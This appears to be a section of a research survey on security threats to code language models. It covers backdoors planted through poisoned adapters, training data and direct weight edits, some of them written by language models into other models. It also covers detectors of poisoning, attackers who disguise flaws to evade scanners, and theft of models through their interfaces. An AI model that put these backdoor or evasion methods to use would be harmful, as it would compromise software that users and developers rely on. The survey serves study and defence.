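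Base models usually come from well-known developers, but anyone can publish an adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) warns that a single malicious adapter can spread quickly through sites such as Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that fuse a malicious adapter with others while keeping both the backdoor and the useful skill.

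*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a poisoning attack on an adapter that turns a small Qwen model into a detector of prompt injection (text written to hijack an AI system's instructions). Adding 10 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones had almost no effect. With 25, every malicious prompt containing the trigger got past the detector, while accuracy on clean prompts was 95.7%, the same as without poisoning. On a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 58% of the time with five poisoned examples and reached its full effect by 15.

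An adapter's small size offers only a little protection. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack's average success rate was 52.8% on adapters of rank 8 and 100% on those of rank 16 and 32. The task was a yes-or-no decision about text, so these numbers may not apply to an adapter that writes code. *Poison with Style*, which used a code formatter's style as the trigger, gives more direct evidence that malicious fine-tuning works on large coding models.

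### Changing weights without training

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, adapted a technique for correcting facts in language models. It treats part of a layer as a lookup table in which an internal pattern, the key, retrieves another pattern, the value. The attacker looks for a change $\Delta$ to the layer's weights $W$ that links the trigger to a new value and leaves the other entries alone:

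$$\Delta^* = \arg\min_{\Delta}\Big(\lVert (W+\Delta)K - V\rVert + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_b - V_b\rVert\Big).$$

$K$ and $V$ are the existing keys and values, $K_b$ contains the trigger's keys, and $V_b$ contains the values that lead to the attacker's answer. Suppose $W$ is the pair (2, 3), an ordinary key is (1, 0) and the trigger's key is (0, 1). The layer returns 2 for the ordinary key and 3 for the trigger's key. Changing the 3 in $W$ to 10 raises the trigger's value to 10 and leaves the ordinary key's value at 2. If the ordinary key were (1, 0.1), the same change would raise its value from 2.3 to 3.0. Overlap between keys therefore causes side effects, which the first term in the formula is meant to limit.

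*BadEdit* reports success rates near 100% on text tasks, few side effects, and a backdoor that survives later fine-tuning. It compares this method with fine-tuning GPT2-XL on 15 poisoned examples, the same number that the editing method needs. Fine-tuning had a success rate of 74% and cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task by about 25%.

Language models can now make such edits. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of a target model and a plain-English description of the backdoor. The five had no examples from the task and weren't allowed to run the target or compute its gradients. All of them put a working backdoor into a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, but only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on an image classifier and on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

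GPT-6 Astra changed six weights in the digit network. It changed 0.02% of the weights in one version of the Qwen model, which sorted news articles by topic. Adding a single word to an article made the edited model file every tested article under sport, while accuracy on clean articles fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%. Fine-tuning on poisoned data had the same success rate but lowered accuracy slightly more, to 94.0%. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) extends this kind of editing to models that read images and text. It also describes a case in which Gemini made a small Qwen model give a planted reply to a question about the weather.

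These backdoors all produce a fixed answer, but a backdoor in a coding assistant has to produce a flaw that fits the surrounding program, which is probably harder to write directly into the weights.

### Tampered models on a public site

In July 2023, Mithril Security demonstrated how an edited model could reach users. It planted a falsehood about the first moon landing in GPT-J, an open language model, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edit was unrelated to code.

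In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face whose files could run malicious code on the computer that loaded them. This threat differs from a backdoor in a model's weights because the attack is in the file's instructions rather than in what the model has learned. A scanner can search a file for suspicious instructions, but that search won't find a backdoor in the weights.

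### What the attacker pays

Pan and colleagues say model poisoning is very stealthy and needs no access to training data, but is resource-intensive and hard to transfer. Most of their evidence comes from other kinds of models, since only one of the seven attacks they discuss under this heading, by Schuster and colleagues, targets code models. Most of the others target text models. They classify the attack on PLBART and CodeT5 as data poisoning, although the attacker runs the training in that attack.

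The cost varies enormously between routes.

| Attack | Examples the attacker used | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in CodeT5's pre-training | 6.2 million | 100 hours on a server with four A100 graphics cards |
| Fine-tuning GPT-2 to suggest insecure settings | 800 to 2,400 files | Five passes over the files |
| Poisoned adapter for the small Qwen model | 571, of which 25 poisoned | 200 training steps |
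| Editing with BadEdit | 15 | Two minutes |
| Editing by GPT-6 Astra | None | No training, and no runs of the target |

"Costly" therefore fairly describes poisoned pre-training but not the other routes. The attacks differ in difficulty as well as method, so the table doesn't show how the cost of planting the same backdoor varies by method. It also leaves out the cost of persuading people to download the model, which may be higher than the cost of planting the backdoor.

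The claim about training data is right in the sense that none of these attackers needed the victim's own data. Most still needed some data, and the attack on pre-training needed millions of examples.

Stealth is harder to judge because an accuracy check is unlikely to reveal any of these backdoors, but the user of a downloaded model can examine its complete weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, correctly classified every adapter in their test, including some for code, without running them.

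### Across tasks, but not across architectures

A poisoned base model can carry its backdoors into many later tasks, as poisoned versions of PLBART and CodeT5 did into five, so poisoning is not "hard to transfer" in every sense. Every developer who fine-tunes a copy of the model may inherit the backdoors without any further work by the attacker.

Poisoned weights don't carry over to another architecture. The six weights that GPT-6 Astra changed in the digit network have no counterparts in a Qwen model, and Li and colleagues had to pre-train PLBART and CodeT5 separately. An attacker can reuse the method but has to repeat the work for each architecture. When Lelle trained three poisoned adapters for a Llama model, with 25 poisoned examples each, two worked almost every time and the third worked 30% of the time.

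*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studied natural backdoors, patterns that act as triggers in code models although nobody planted them. It found that they transfer between models that share a fine-tuning dataset, an architecture or learned knowledge, and that their main cause is dataset bias. An attacker who wants to reach several unrelated models is therefore probably better off poisoning a dataset they share than altering one model's weights.

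## Detecting poisoned data and poisoned models

Defenders can search a shared dataset for poisoned files, but when an attacker alters a model's weights, only the model is left to examine. Defenders' options also depend on their access. A company that trains its own model has the training files. Someone who downloads a model has the weights but rarely the data, and a user of a hosted assistant can only send inputs and read the outputs.

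### Outliers in the training data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering come from research on images. In both, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and then examines the model's internal representation of each example.

Spectral signatures rely on poisoned examples differing from the rest in a shared direction. Each example $x_j$ gets an outlier score

$$\tau_j = \big((R(x_j) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

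where $R(x_j)$ is the model's representation of the example, $\bar{R}$ is the average representation, and $v$ is the direction in which the representations vary most. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as they think are poisoned.

Suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), and two examples differ from the average by (3, 4) and (4, −3). Both lie 5 units from the average, but the first scores 25 and the second scores 0. If poisoning shifts examples in the second direction, the defender will miss them. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the method to code and got better results by measuring along ten directions instead of one.

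In activation clustering, the defender records the activity of the model's last hidden layer for every example, compresses these records, and uses them to sort the examples into two groups. An unusually small group is suspect. The sorting always produces two groups, even when nothing is poisoned.

### Better settings, chosen in hindsight

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether spectral signatures do badly on code because researchers use poor settings. They poisoned the training data of models that summarize Python functions, and without a defence the trigger always worked. They then tried 28 settings against each of nine attacks, each time deleting the flagged examples, retraining the model and measuring how often the trigger still worked.

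The table shows the trigger's success rate after cleaning, in percent, first with the usual setting and then with the best one.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dead code every time | 0 → 0 | 98.3 → 28.1 | 100 → 42.1 |
| Varied dead code | 0 → 0 | 100 → 4.3 | 100 → 99.0 |
| Names chosen for each function (AFRAIDOOR) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 39.0 → 13.7 |

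Better settings clearly help, but a defender can't choose them by measuring how often the trigger works, because that requires knowing the trigger. No setting was best against every attack, and the best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate, which a defender doesn't usually know either. At a rate of 1%, the trigger worked 10.8% of the time on average when Le and colleagues used ten or more directions, and 97.8% of the time when they used three or fewer. At higher rates, fewer directions did slightly better.

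The share of poisoned examples found was a poor predictor of whether the defence worked. Its rank correlation with the defence's actual success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of remaining examples that were clean. But an attack can still succeed when almost all the remaining examples are clean. In a test on the newer Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the fixed dead-code trigger worked every time even though only about one in 1,200 remaining examples was poisoned.

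### Poison without a trigger

A trigger gives the poisoned examples something in common. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested detectors on an attack that uses no trigger. The training data pairs English descriptions with Python code, and the attacker keeps the description but replaces secure code with an insecure version that does the same job.

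Improta poisoned 5% to 20% of 1,200 examples and trained three models on them. Detection with spectral signatures worked best on CodeT5+, but it found only 28% of the poisoned examples at the 5% rate, and 86% of the examples it flagged were clean. At the 20% rate, it found 25%. On CodeBERT, it found 2%. It flagged about 10% of the examples even when none were poisoned.

Activation clustering was erratic. On clean data it flagged from 1% to 61% of the examples, depending on the model and the clustering method. Its F1 score for poisoned examples never exceeded 0.40.

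Static analysis did better. Improta ran Semgrep, which doesn't need a trained model.

| Poisoned examples | Found | Clean examples wrongly flagged | Share of flagged examples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 91 (7.6%) | 0% |
| 60 | 35 (58%) | 80 (7.0%) | 30% |
| 120 | 73 (61%) | 62 (5.7%) | 54% |
| 240 | 149 (62%) | 38 (4.0%) | 80% |

The detection rate hardly changed when the number of poisoned examples rose from 60 to 240, but flagged examples were far more likely to be poisoned, mainly because there were more poisoned examples to find. Semgrep would probably find fewer of the flaws planted by CodeBreaker, which disguises them from static analysis tools.

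### Code that becomes more natural when a word is removed

Programmers write repetitive code, so even a simple statistical model can often guess the next token. A trigger tends to break this repetition. ONION, a defence designed for ordinary text, deletes each word in turn and flags those whose removal makes the rest more predictable. It raises far too many false alarms on code, because rare but harmless names are also hard to predict.

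Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, get around this with KillBadCode, which adds up the evidence over the whole dataset:

1. The defender trains a small model on about 2,000 clean snippets to predict each token from the few before it.
2. For every token in every training file, KillBadCode deletes the token and measures how much more predictable the file becomes.
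3. It adds up these gains for each distinct token and treats the ten with the highest totals as triggers.
4. It deletes every file that contains one of them.

Suppose deleting a rare but harmless name improves a file's score by 0.3, while deleting the trigger improves it by 0.1. If the name occurs in two files and the trigger in 200, the total improvement is 0.6 for the name and 20 for the trigger, so the trigger stands out.

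Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data with five kinds of trigger. The table gives average results for two of their four tasks, in percent.

| Method | Vulnerability detection: poison found | Vulnerability detection: false positives | Code search: poison found | Code search: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 27.2 | 26.2 | 16.8 | 26.8 |
| Spectral signatures | 26.1 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
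| ONION | 25.1 | 69.2 | 43.1 | 79.5 |
| KillBadCode | 100 | 10.1 | 100 | 6.1 |

KillBadCode found every poisoned file in all 20 combinations of trigger and task. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.4% and was highest for renamed variables. (The abstract gives an average of 8.3%, but the 20 results average 6.8%.) Deleting the flagged files cut the trigger's success rate against a vulnerability detector from 99.2% to 33.5%, close to the 30.8% for a model that was never poisoned, and hardly changed accuracy.

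The paper also reports that about 90% of the files flagged in the vulnerability detection task were poisoned. That figure fits a test with equal numbers of clean and poisoned files. In a training set with 1% poison, the same detection and false positive rates would mean that about 9% of flagged files were poisoned.

KillBadCode's perfect detection rate depends on the tokenizer. When Sun and colleagues split the code into tokens with CodeBERT's tokenizer instead of CodeLlama's, detection for the vulnerability task fell from 100% to 8.4%. KillBadCode also needs a recurring trigger, which AFRAIDOOR and triggerless attacks lack, but Sun and colleagues tested neither. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) describes an attack on assistants that look up existing code before writing their own. When there were only ten poisoned samples,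 three detectors, including KillBadCode, found effectively nothing.

### What 250 files in a million do to a detection rate

Suppose a developer has a million training files, of which 250 are poisoned. A detector finds 90% of the poisoned files and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It therefore flags 225 poisoned files and about 49,990 clean ones, so the share of flagged files that are poisoned is

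$$\frac{225}{225 + 49{,}990} \approx 0.45\%.$$

Whether poisoning is detectable here depends on what the developer wants to do. Deleting everything flagged works quite well, because it removes 5% of the data and leaves 25 poisoned files, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who expects this can plant 2,500 files, of which 250 would remain.

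Finding the attacker's files is much harder. Reading 50,000 files at a minute each would take more than 800 hours, and a reader could easily miss a well-disguised one.

The number of flags also doesn't show whether an attack happened. A clean dataset would produce about 50,000 flags too, and that number could easily vary by 200 by chance, which is roughly the difference the 250 poisoned files make.

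For at least half of the flagged files to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean file in 4,400, or 0.02%. KillBadCode's lowest false positive rate across its 20 tests was 0.53%. Most experiments also use far more poison than the 0.025% in this example. Sun and colleagues used 1% in their main tests, and Improta used at least 5%. A claim that a detector works therefore means little without the poisoning rate and the false positive rate.

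### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a model can test how it behaves, even though they can't search its training data. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, which needs neither the trigger nor the weights. The paper's lead author also led the work on CodeBreaker.

CodeScan exploits a side effect of poisoning. Once a poisoned model has the first token of the flawed code, it tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. The scanner doesn't know that token, so it tries the whole vocabulary:

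1. The defender chooses a type of flaw and 20 ordinary, unfinished programs in which it could occur.
2. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of all 20 programs and lets the model continue each one for up to 60 tokens.
3. It converts each line into a syntax tree, replaces names and values with placeholders, and groups the continuations by structure.
4. If one structure dominates, it moves on to the next line. If the continuations differ too much, it stops and keeps the part they shared.
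5. It rebuilds the most common version of the shared code and asks another language model, GPT-5-mini, whether this contains the chosen flaw. If so, it reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it tries the next token.

In step 4, a structure dominates if it has more than five continuations and at least twice as many as the runner-up. Groups of 12, 5 and 3 pass this test. When no group passes, CodeScan computes the entropy

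$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of continuations in group $i$ and $K$ is the number of groups. It stops if $H$ exceeds 85% of the maximum, $\log_2 K$, and otherwise follows the two largest groups. For groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4, $H$ is 1.99 out of a possible 2, so CodeScan stops.

The final check by GPT-5-mini matters because harmless code can be just as repetitive. For example, a model may list the months every time after the word `month`. BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, checks only for repetition and wrongly flagged 70% of the clean models.

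Yan and colleagues tested 117 models: 84 poisoned and 27 clean versions of three models with about 7 billion parameters (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2), and six poisoned models with 14 to 34 billion parameters. They used a plain attack, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, with and without triggers, at poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. The flaws these attacks planted were cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks and a server that accepts connections from every network.

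CodeScan flagged all 84 of the smaller poisoned models and recovered the right flaw in 81. It also found the flaw in all six larger ones. It wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models (7.4%), but with so few clean models the true rate could be from about 1% to 24%. False alarms are easier to handle when scanning models than when scanning datasets, because there are few models to check and each report includes the suspicious code.

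Scanning a poisoned model for one type of flaw took 58 minutes on average. In a sample of successful scans, the calls to GPT-5-mini cost less than two cents, not counting the cost of running the scanned model. A clean model takes longer because the scan continues until it has tried every token or reached the six-hour limit. Checking for 20 types of flaw could therefore take up to five days on one machine.

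The scanner also can't distinguish a planted flaw from an insecure pattern the model learned from ordinary code. Clean models often wrote a line that accepts connections from every network, because it is common in tutorials. Yan and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to ignore that line, so the scanner would miss it if an attacker planted it.

### Changing one input and watching the answer

A defender can also check each input as it arrives. ONION does this by deleting surprising tokens, but deleting tokens from a program can easily break it. Another option is to delete part of the input and see whether the target model's answer changes. If a detector labels a program safe but changes its answer when one unused line is removed, that line may be a trigger, though the answers of clean models can also depend on small details. STRIP, which *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) lists among the classic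 defences, instead mixes an input with others and treats unusually constant answers as suspicious.

Defenses that delete or test one token at a time can miss a trigger made of several tokens. Sun and colleagues split a dead-code trigger into tokens and added them to clean programs one at a time. No token lowered the poisoned model's F1 score by more than 0.01, although the whole trigger made the model fail almost completely. CodeDetector, an earlier method, looks for tokens that lower performance by at least 0.3, so it would miss all of them.

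A backdoored code search model learns to rank snippets with the trigger highly when the query contains a particular target word. *MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests for backdoors by changing the query. It treats the ten most common query words as possible targets and makes two new versions of each query, one with the suspected word replaced by a rare synonym and one with it masked. It then reranks the original top 50 results for each version and flags the query if their order changes more than average.

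In one example, a poisoned snippet fell from 25th place to 34th with one version and 36th with the other. The signal is weak, though, because changing a word also affects a clean model's results. In a preliminary test with synonyms, the average change in rank was 100.8 for a poisoned model and 86.9 for a clean one.

On CodeBERT, with 10% of the queries poisoned, only 19.5% of the queries that MT4DP flagged were poisoned. Its average F1 score was 27.3%, well above ONION's 9.4% but still low. Its average accuracy was 75.2%, whereas a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%. MT4DP uses the average score as its cut-off, so it will also flag some queries when the model is clean.

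Counting flags by word shows that MT4DP is better at identifying the attacker's target word than at judging a single query. In one attack that targeted the word "file", MT4DP flagged 63 of the 100 queries containing it and 194 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 22%. No other word had more than 37 flagged queries out of 100.

### The evidence each attack leaves, and how to remove a backdoor

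| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted files | In the dataset and its copies, often with a record of who published them | None that the victim can see |
| Weights | Usually no unpoisoned version to compare with | Differences from the original, if the attacker altered a public model |
| Behaviour | Flawed answers, mostly when the trigger is present | The same |
| Simplest remedy | Delete the files and retrain | Discard the copy and get the original |

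Data poisoning leaves more evidence than direct changes to a model's weights, but only defenders who have the training data can examine it. To other defenders the two attacks look much the same, and a behavioural scanner can catch both. Yan and colleagues used BadEdit to write a backdoor directly into CodeLlama's weights, and the scanner CodeScan found it. Comparing a model's weights with the original is most useful when the model is supposed to be an exact copy. Changed weights are normal in an adapter or a fine-tuned model, so the defender needs to recognise which changes are suspicious, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did for adapters.

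Poisoning can also have side effects. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests ways of recovering triggers from about 800 backdoored general-purpose models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some gave very different results on tests of truthfulness, and some became easier to jailbreak. These effects could be a reason to inspect a model more closely, but they don't identify the trigger. The models also weren't backdoored to write flawed code.

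Developers can't always retrain a model, and a downloaded model may have no clean original. *Securing Code Understanding* reports that unlearning, which trains a model to drop an unwanted association, effectively reduces natural backdoors. But the defender has to find the pattern first, and the same paper found that examples with natural triggers are hard to separate from clean ones in the model's representations. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* presents a defence that runs while the model writes Verilog, a language for designing chips. Such a defence can block the flawed output without changing the weights, but the backdoor stays in the model.

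### Attackers who know the defence

Among the main studies of detectors for code described here, only those of KillBadCode and CodeScan included attackers who knew how the detector worked.

Sun and colleagues tried two ways of choosing triggers that look more natural. KillBadCode still found 96.5% and 94.9% of the poisoned files on average, with false positive rates of 5.4% and 7.1%. Sun and colleagues also tried a word that occurs in 61% of the Python files. It didn't make the code look odd, but it was a weak trigger because it already appeared with many different answers in the training data.

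Yan and colleagues first varied the poisoning rate on CodeLlama to see whether an attacker could plant a working backdoor too weak for CodeScan to detect. When given the first token of the flawed code, CodeScan recovered the flaw even at rates where the attack rarely worked. No rate let the attack succeed often and still escape detection.

They then planted three differently written versions of the same flaw in one model. CodeScan found two and missed the third. One detection is enough to show that the model is poisoned. The missed version was also a weak attack, appearing among the first five suggestions for only two of 20 prompts.

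Disguising the flaw worked better. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the flawed code until GPT-5 itself no longer detected the flaw. GPT-5-mini then reported the wrong flaw, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol correctly described what the code did but reported no vulnerability. CodeScan still recovered the planted code when the researchers supplied its first token, but they had to identify the flaw by hand. They count this as a success, but an automatic scan with GPT-5-mini could have missed the flaw.

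Le and colleagues included AFRAIDOOR, but its names adapt to each function rather than to the defence. Improta's attack also wasn't designed to evade any particular detector, yet it defeated most of them. Chen and colleagues didn't test MT4DP against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could target the eleventh most common word, which the method never checks.

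## Stealing a code model through its interface

Model stealing leaves the target unchanged, so a defender who inspects its training data or weights will find no sign of the attack. The evidence is in the queries, most of which look like ordinary use. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacks into functionality extraction, which trains a copy that behaves like the target, and component extraction, which recovers parts of the target, such as its weights.

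A copy of the behaviour can be a completely different and much smaller network. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the data that the attacker collects as

$$D_{ext} = \{(x_i, M(x_i)) : 1 \le i \le N\},$$

where $M$ is the target, $x_i$ is a query, $M(x_i)$ is the target's answer and $N$ is the number of queries the attacker can afford. The attacker then trains on these pairs as if people had written the answers.

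### From queries to a copy

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, did this to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. They copied its ability to write Python from a description, translate Java into C# and summarize functions. For each task, the attack had five steps:

1. They took inputs from a public dataset and added an instruction, such as a request to summarize the code in one sentence. They used 2,000 queries for writing code, 10,000 for translation and 8,000 for summarization.
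2. They sent the queries to the target and saved its answers.
3. They discarded summaries that were too short or too long, and code that a parser couldn't read.
4. They fine-tuned CodeT5 or CodeBERT on the remaining pairs, which took about five and a half hours on average on a machine with four graphics cards.
5. They tested the copy on a second dataset, whose training examples the attacker was not allowed to use.

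The parser rejected 21% to 29% of the translations, but many of those were probably fine. It also rejected 17% of the reference answers, because a function cut out of its program often doesn't parse on its own.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of querying the model. The attacker can send only the question, add a few worked examples, or use two queries to ask first for the reasoning and then for the answer. The table shows how similar the resulting CodeT5 copies' outputs were to reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores use BLEU for summaries and CodeBLEU for code. CodeBLEU also compares syntax trees and data flow.

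| Task | Question only | With examples | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python | 23.4 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| Translating Java to C# | 36.3 | 72.2 | 34.6 |
| Summarizing | 11.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |

Adding examples doubled the translation score. Asking the target model for reasoning produced the best copy only for writing code, and even there only 13 of the 150 answers the researchers read contained meaningful reasoning. For summarization, 7 of 150 did.

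The next table compares the best copies with the target. The "public answers" column gives results for a CodeT5 model trained on the public dataset's own answers instead of the target's, so it shows what the attacker could have achieved without stealing anything.

| Task | Target | CodeT5 copy | CodeBERT copy | CodeT5, public answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python | 27.5 | 24.8 | 18.6 | 11.5 |
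| Translating Java to C# | 69.2 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 27.2 |
| Summarizing | 12.9 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |

For the two tasks that produce code, the stolen answers were worth far more than the public ones. For summarization they added almost nothing.

Li and colleagues report that the copies outperformed the target by 10.33% on average, but that lead comes from summarization. The CodeT5 copy scored 37% higher than the target on summarization, 4% higher on translation and 10% lower on writing code. The reference summaries are very short, such as "Patch a resource", and the target lost points for writing fuller ones. Li and colleagues didn't run any of the generated code, and a program can closely resemble the reference but not work.

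Copying the model took surprisingly few queries. For writing code, a copy made with 100 queries scored about 16.4, well above the 11.5 from public answers. Another 1,900 queries raised the score to 24.8.

The paper gives costs only for summarization and doesn't state the currency. The cost rises from 11.24 with one example per query to 53.29 with five. The best copy used four examples and cost 42.85, or about half a cent per query if the figures are in dollars and cover all 8,000 queries. Copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, which cost a tenth as much to query, scored about 93% as high.

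### Doing the task well, or making the same mistakes

A copy can perform a task well without behaving much like the original model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Jagielski and colleagues (2020) with distinguishing accuracy extraction, which aims for a copy that does well on ordinary inputs, from fidelity extraction, which aims for one that matches the target even on adversarial inputs.

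Suppose a vulnerability detector classifies 90 of 100 functions correctly. One copy misclassifies a different ten functions, so it agrees with the detector on only 80. Another misclassifies the same ten and agrees on all 100. Both copies are 90% accurate, so either would do for someone who wants a free detector, but an attacker looking for flawed functions that the original will miss needs the second.

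Li and colleagues measured how close the copies came to the reference answers, but not how often they agreed with the target. The results of their evasion attack, which used a copy as a surrogate for the target, give some idea of that copy's fidelity. The attack hid each token of a program in turn to find the ones that most affected the copy's attention scores, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. It then rewrote those parts until the copy's summary was wrong, and sent the altered program to the target three times.

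Of up to 90 candidate programs built to mislead the stolen copy, 9.5% misled the target every time and another 4.8% did so at least once. The best of three earlier attacks misled the target every time with 1.1% of its candidates, but it often broke the program. The other two, which were meant to preserve the program's behaviour, never misled the target consistently. The stolen copy therefore helped, but about 86% of the candidates had no effect on the target, which suggests that the target did not share most of the copy's mistakes.

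Some of the successes may not be valid adversarial examples either. In the paper's main illustration, the attack replaces `x` with `x*x/x` in a program that checks whether a number is a palindrome. The new version divides by zero when `x` is 0, which is a palindrome.

An attacker may not need to steal a surrogate at all, since attacks built on freely available models often transfer.

### Recovering the weights

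Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered actual weights from commercial models. In its last step, a language model multiplies a short list of internal numbers, $h$, by a large table of weights, $W$, to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

$$z = Wh.$$

There may be 50,000 scores but only a few thousand internal numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. Sun and colleagues identify this constraint as the key to the attack. An attacker who collects enough complete lists of scores can count the independent directions in which they vary, which gives the length of $h$.

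Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary returns the scores (2, 4, 6) for one query and (5, 10, 15) for another. Both are multiples of (1, 2, 3), so $h$ contains a single number. But the same scores result whether $W$ is (1, 2, 3), with $h$ equal to 2 and then 5, or (2, 4, 6), with $h$ equal to 1 and then 2.5. In a real model, the attacker similarly recovers $W$ only up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

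Carlini and colleagues recovered this table for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. They found that $h$ had 1,024 numbers in ada and 2,048 in babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the length of $h$, and estimated that recovering the whole table would cost less than $2,000.

The attack didn't recover any of the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, so the result is not a usable model. In a model with 7 billion weights, 4,096 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would hold about 3% of the weights. The attack also needs an interface that reveals information about the scores, and OpenAI and Google restricted theirs in response. Anyone who wants a working substitute for a code model has to copy its behaviour instead.

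### Copying coding skills by the million

Li and colleagues copied one narrow skill at a time into a small model. Since early 2026, AI companies have described much larger campaigns to copy broad skills into large models. This is usually called distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

In February 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives the letter's figures. In September, Anthropic accused seven laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. All the numbers in the table are Anthropic's.

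| Statement | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
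| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't simply be added.

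Coding was a main target. According to Anthropic, MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding and tool use, and Moonshot's targets included coding, data analysis and agents that operate a computer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Alibaba's later campaign focused on software engineering and long tasks for agents, among other things.

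In these campaigns, several laboratories collected Claude's answers and also tried to obtain its reasoning, which shows a student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic states that Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct developers' working environments from recorded sessions, and that Zhipu used it to grade other models' outputs and to write and test training tasks.

An attacker can also copy a model's ability to grade answers. Sun and colleagues trained copies of several grading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the target to score each answer once, then worked out comparisons and rankings from the scores. Ten scored answers to the same question give 45 pairs to train on without further queries. The best copy made the right choice between two answers 87.0% of the time. A developer could use such a copy to train other models, though the experiments used general instructions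 rather than code.

The laboratories also found better sources of queries than public datasets. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept exchanges for training. Such queries are realistic because they come from real work. SenseTime allegedly bought recorded conversations from data vendors, which would let it train on Claude's answers without sending the queries itself.

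An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Some of Moonshot's exchanges served its customers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected. The totals therefore measure how heavily the laboratories used Claude, but only roughly indicate how much they copied.

### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that saw the same activity. The public statements describe this evidence but don't include enough of it for an outsider to check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the accused companies, and it supports restricting chip exports and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for doing so.

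In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) similarly accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after the middle of that year, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published.

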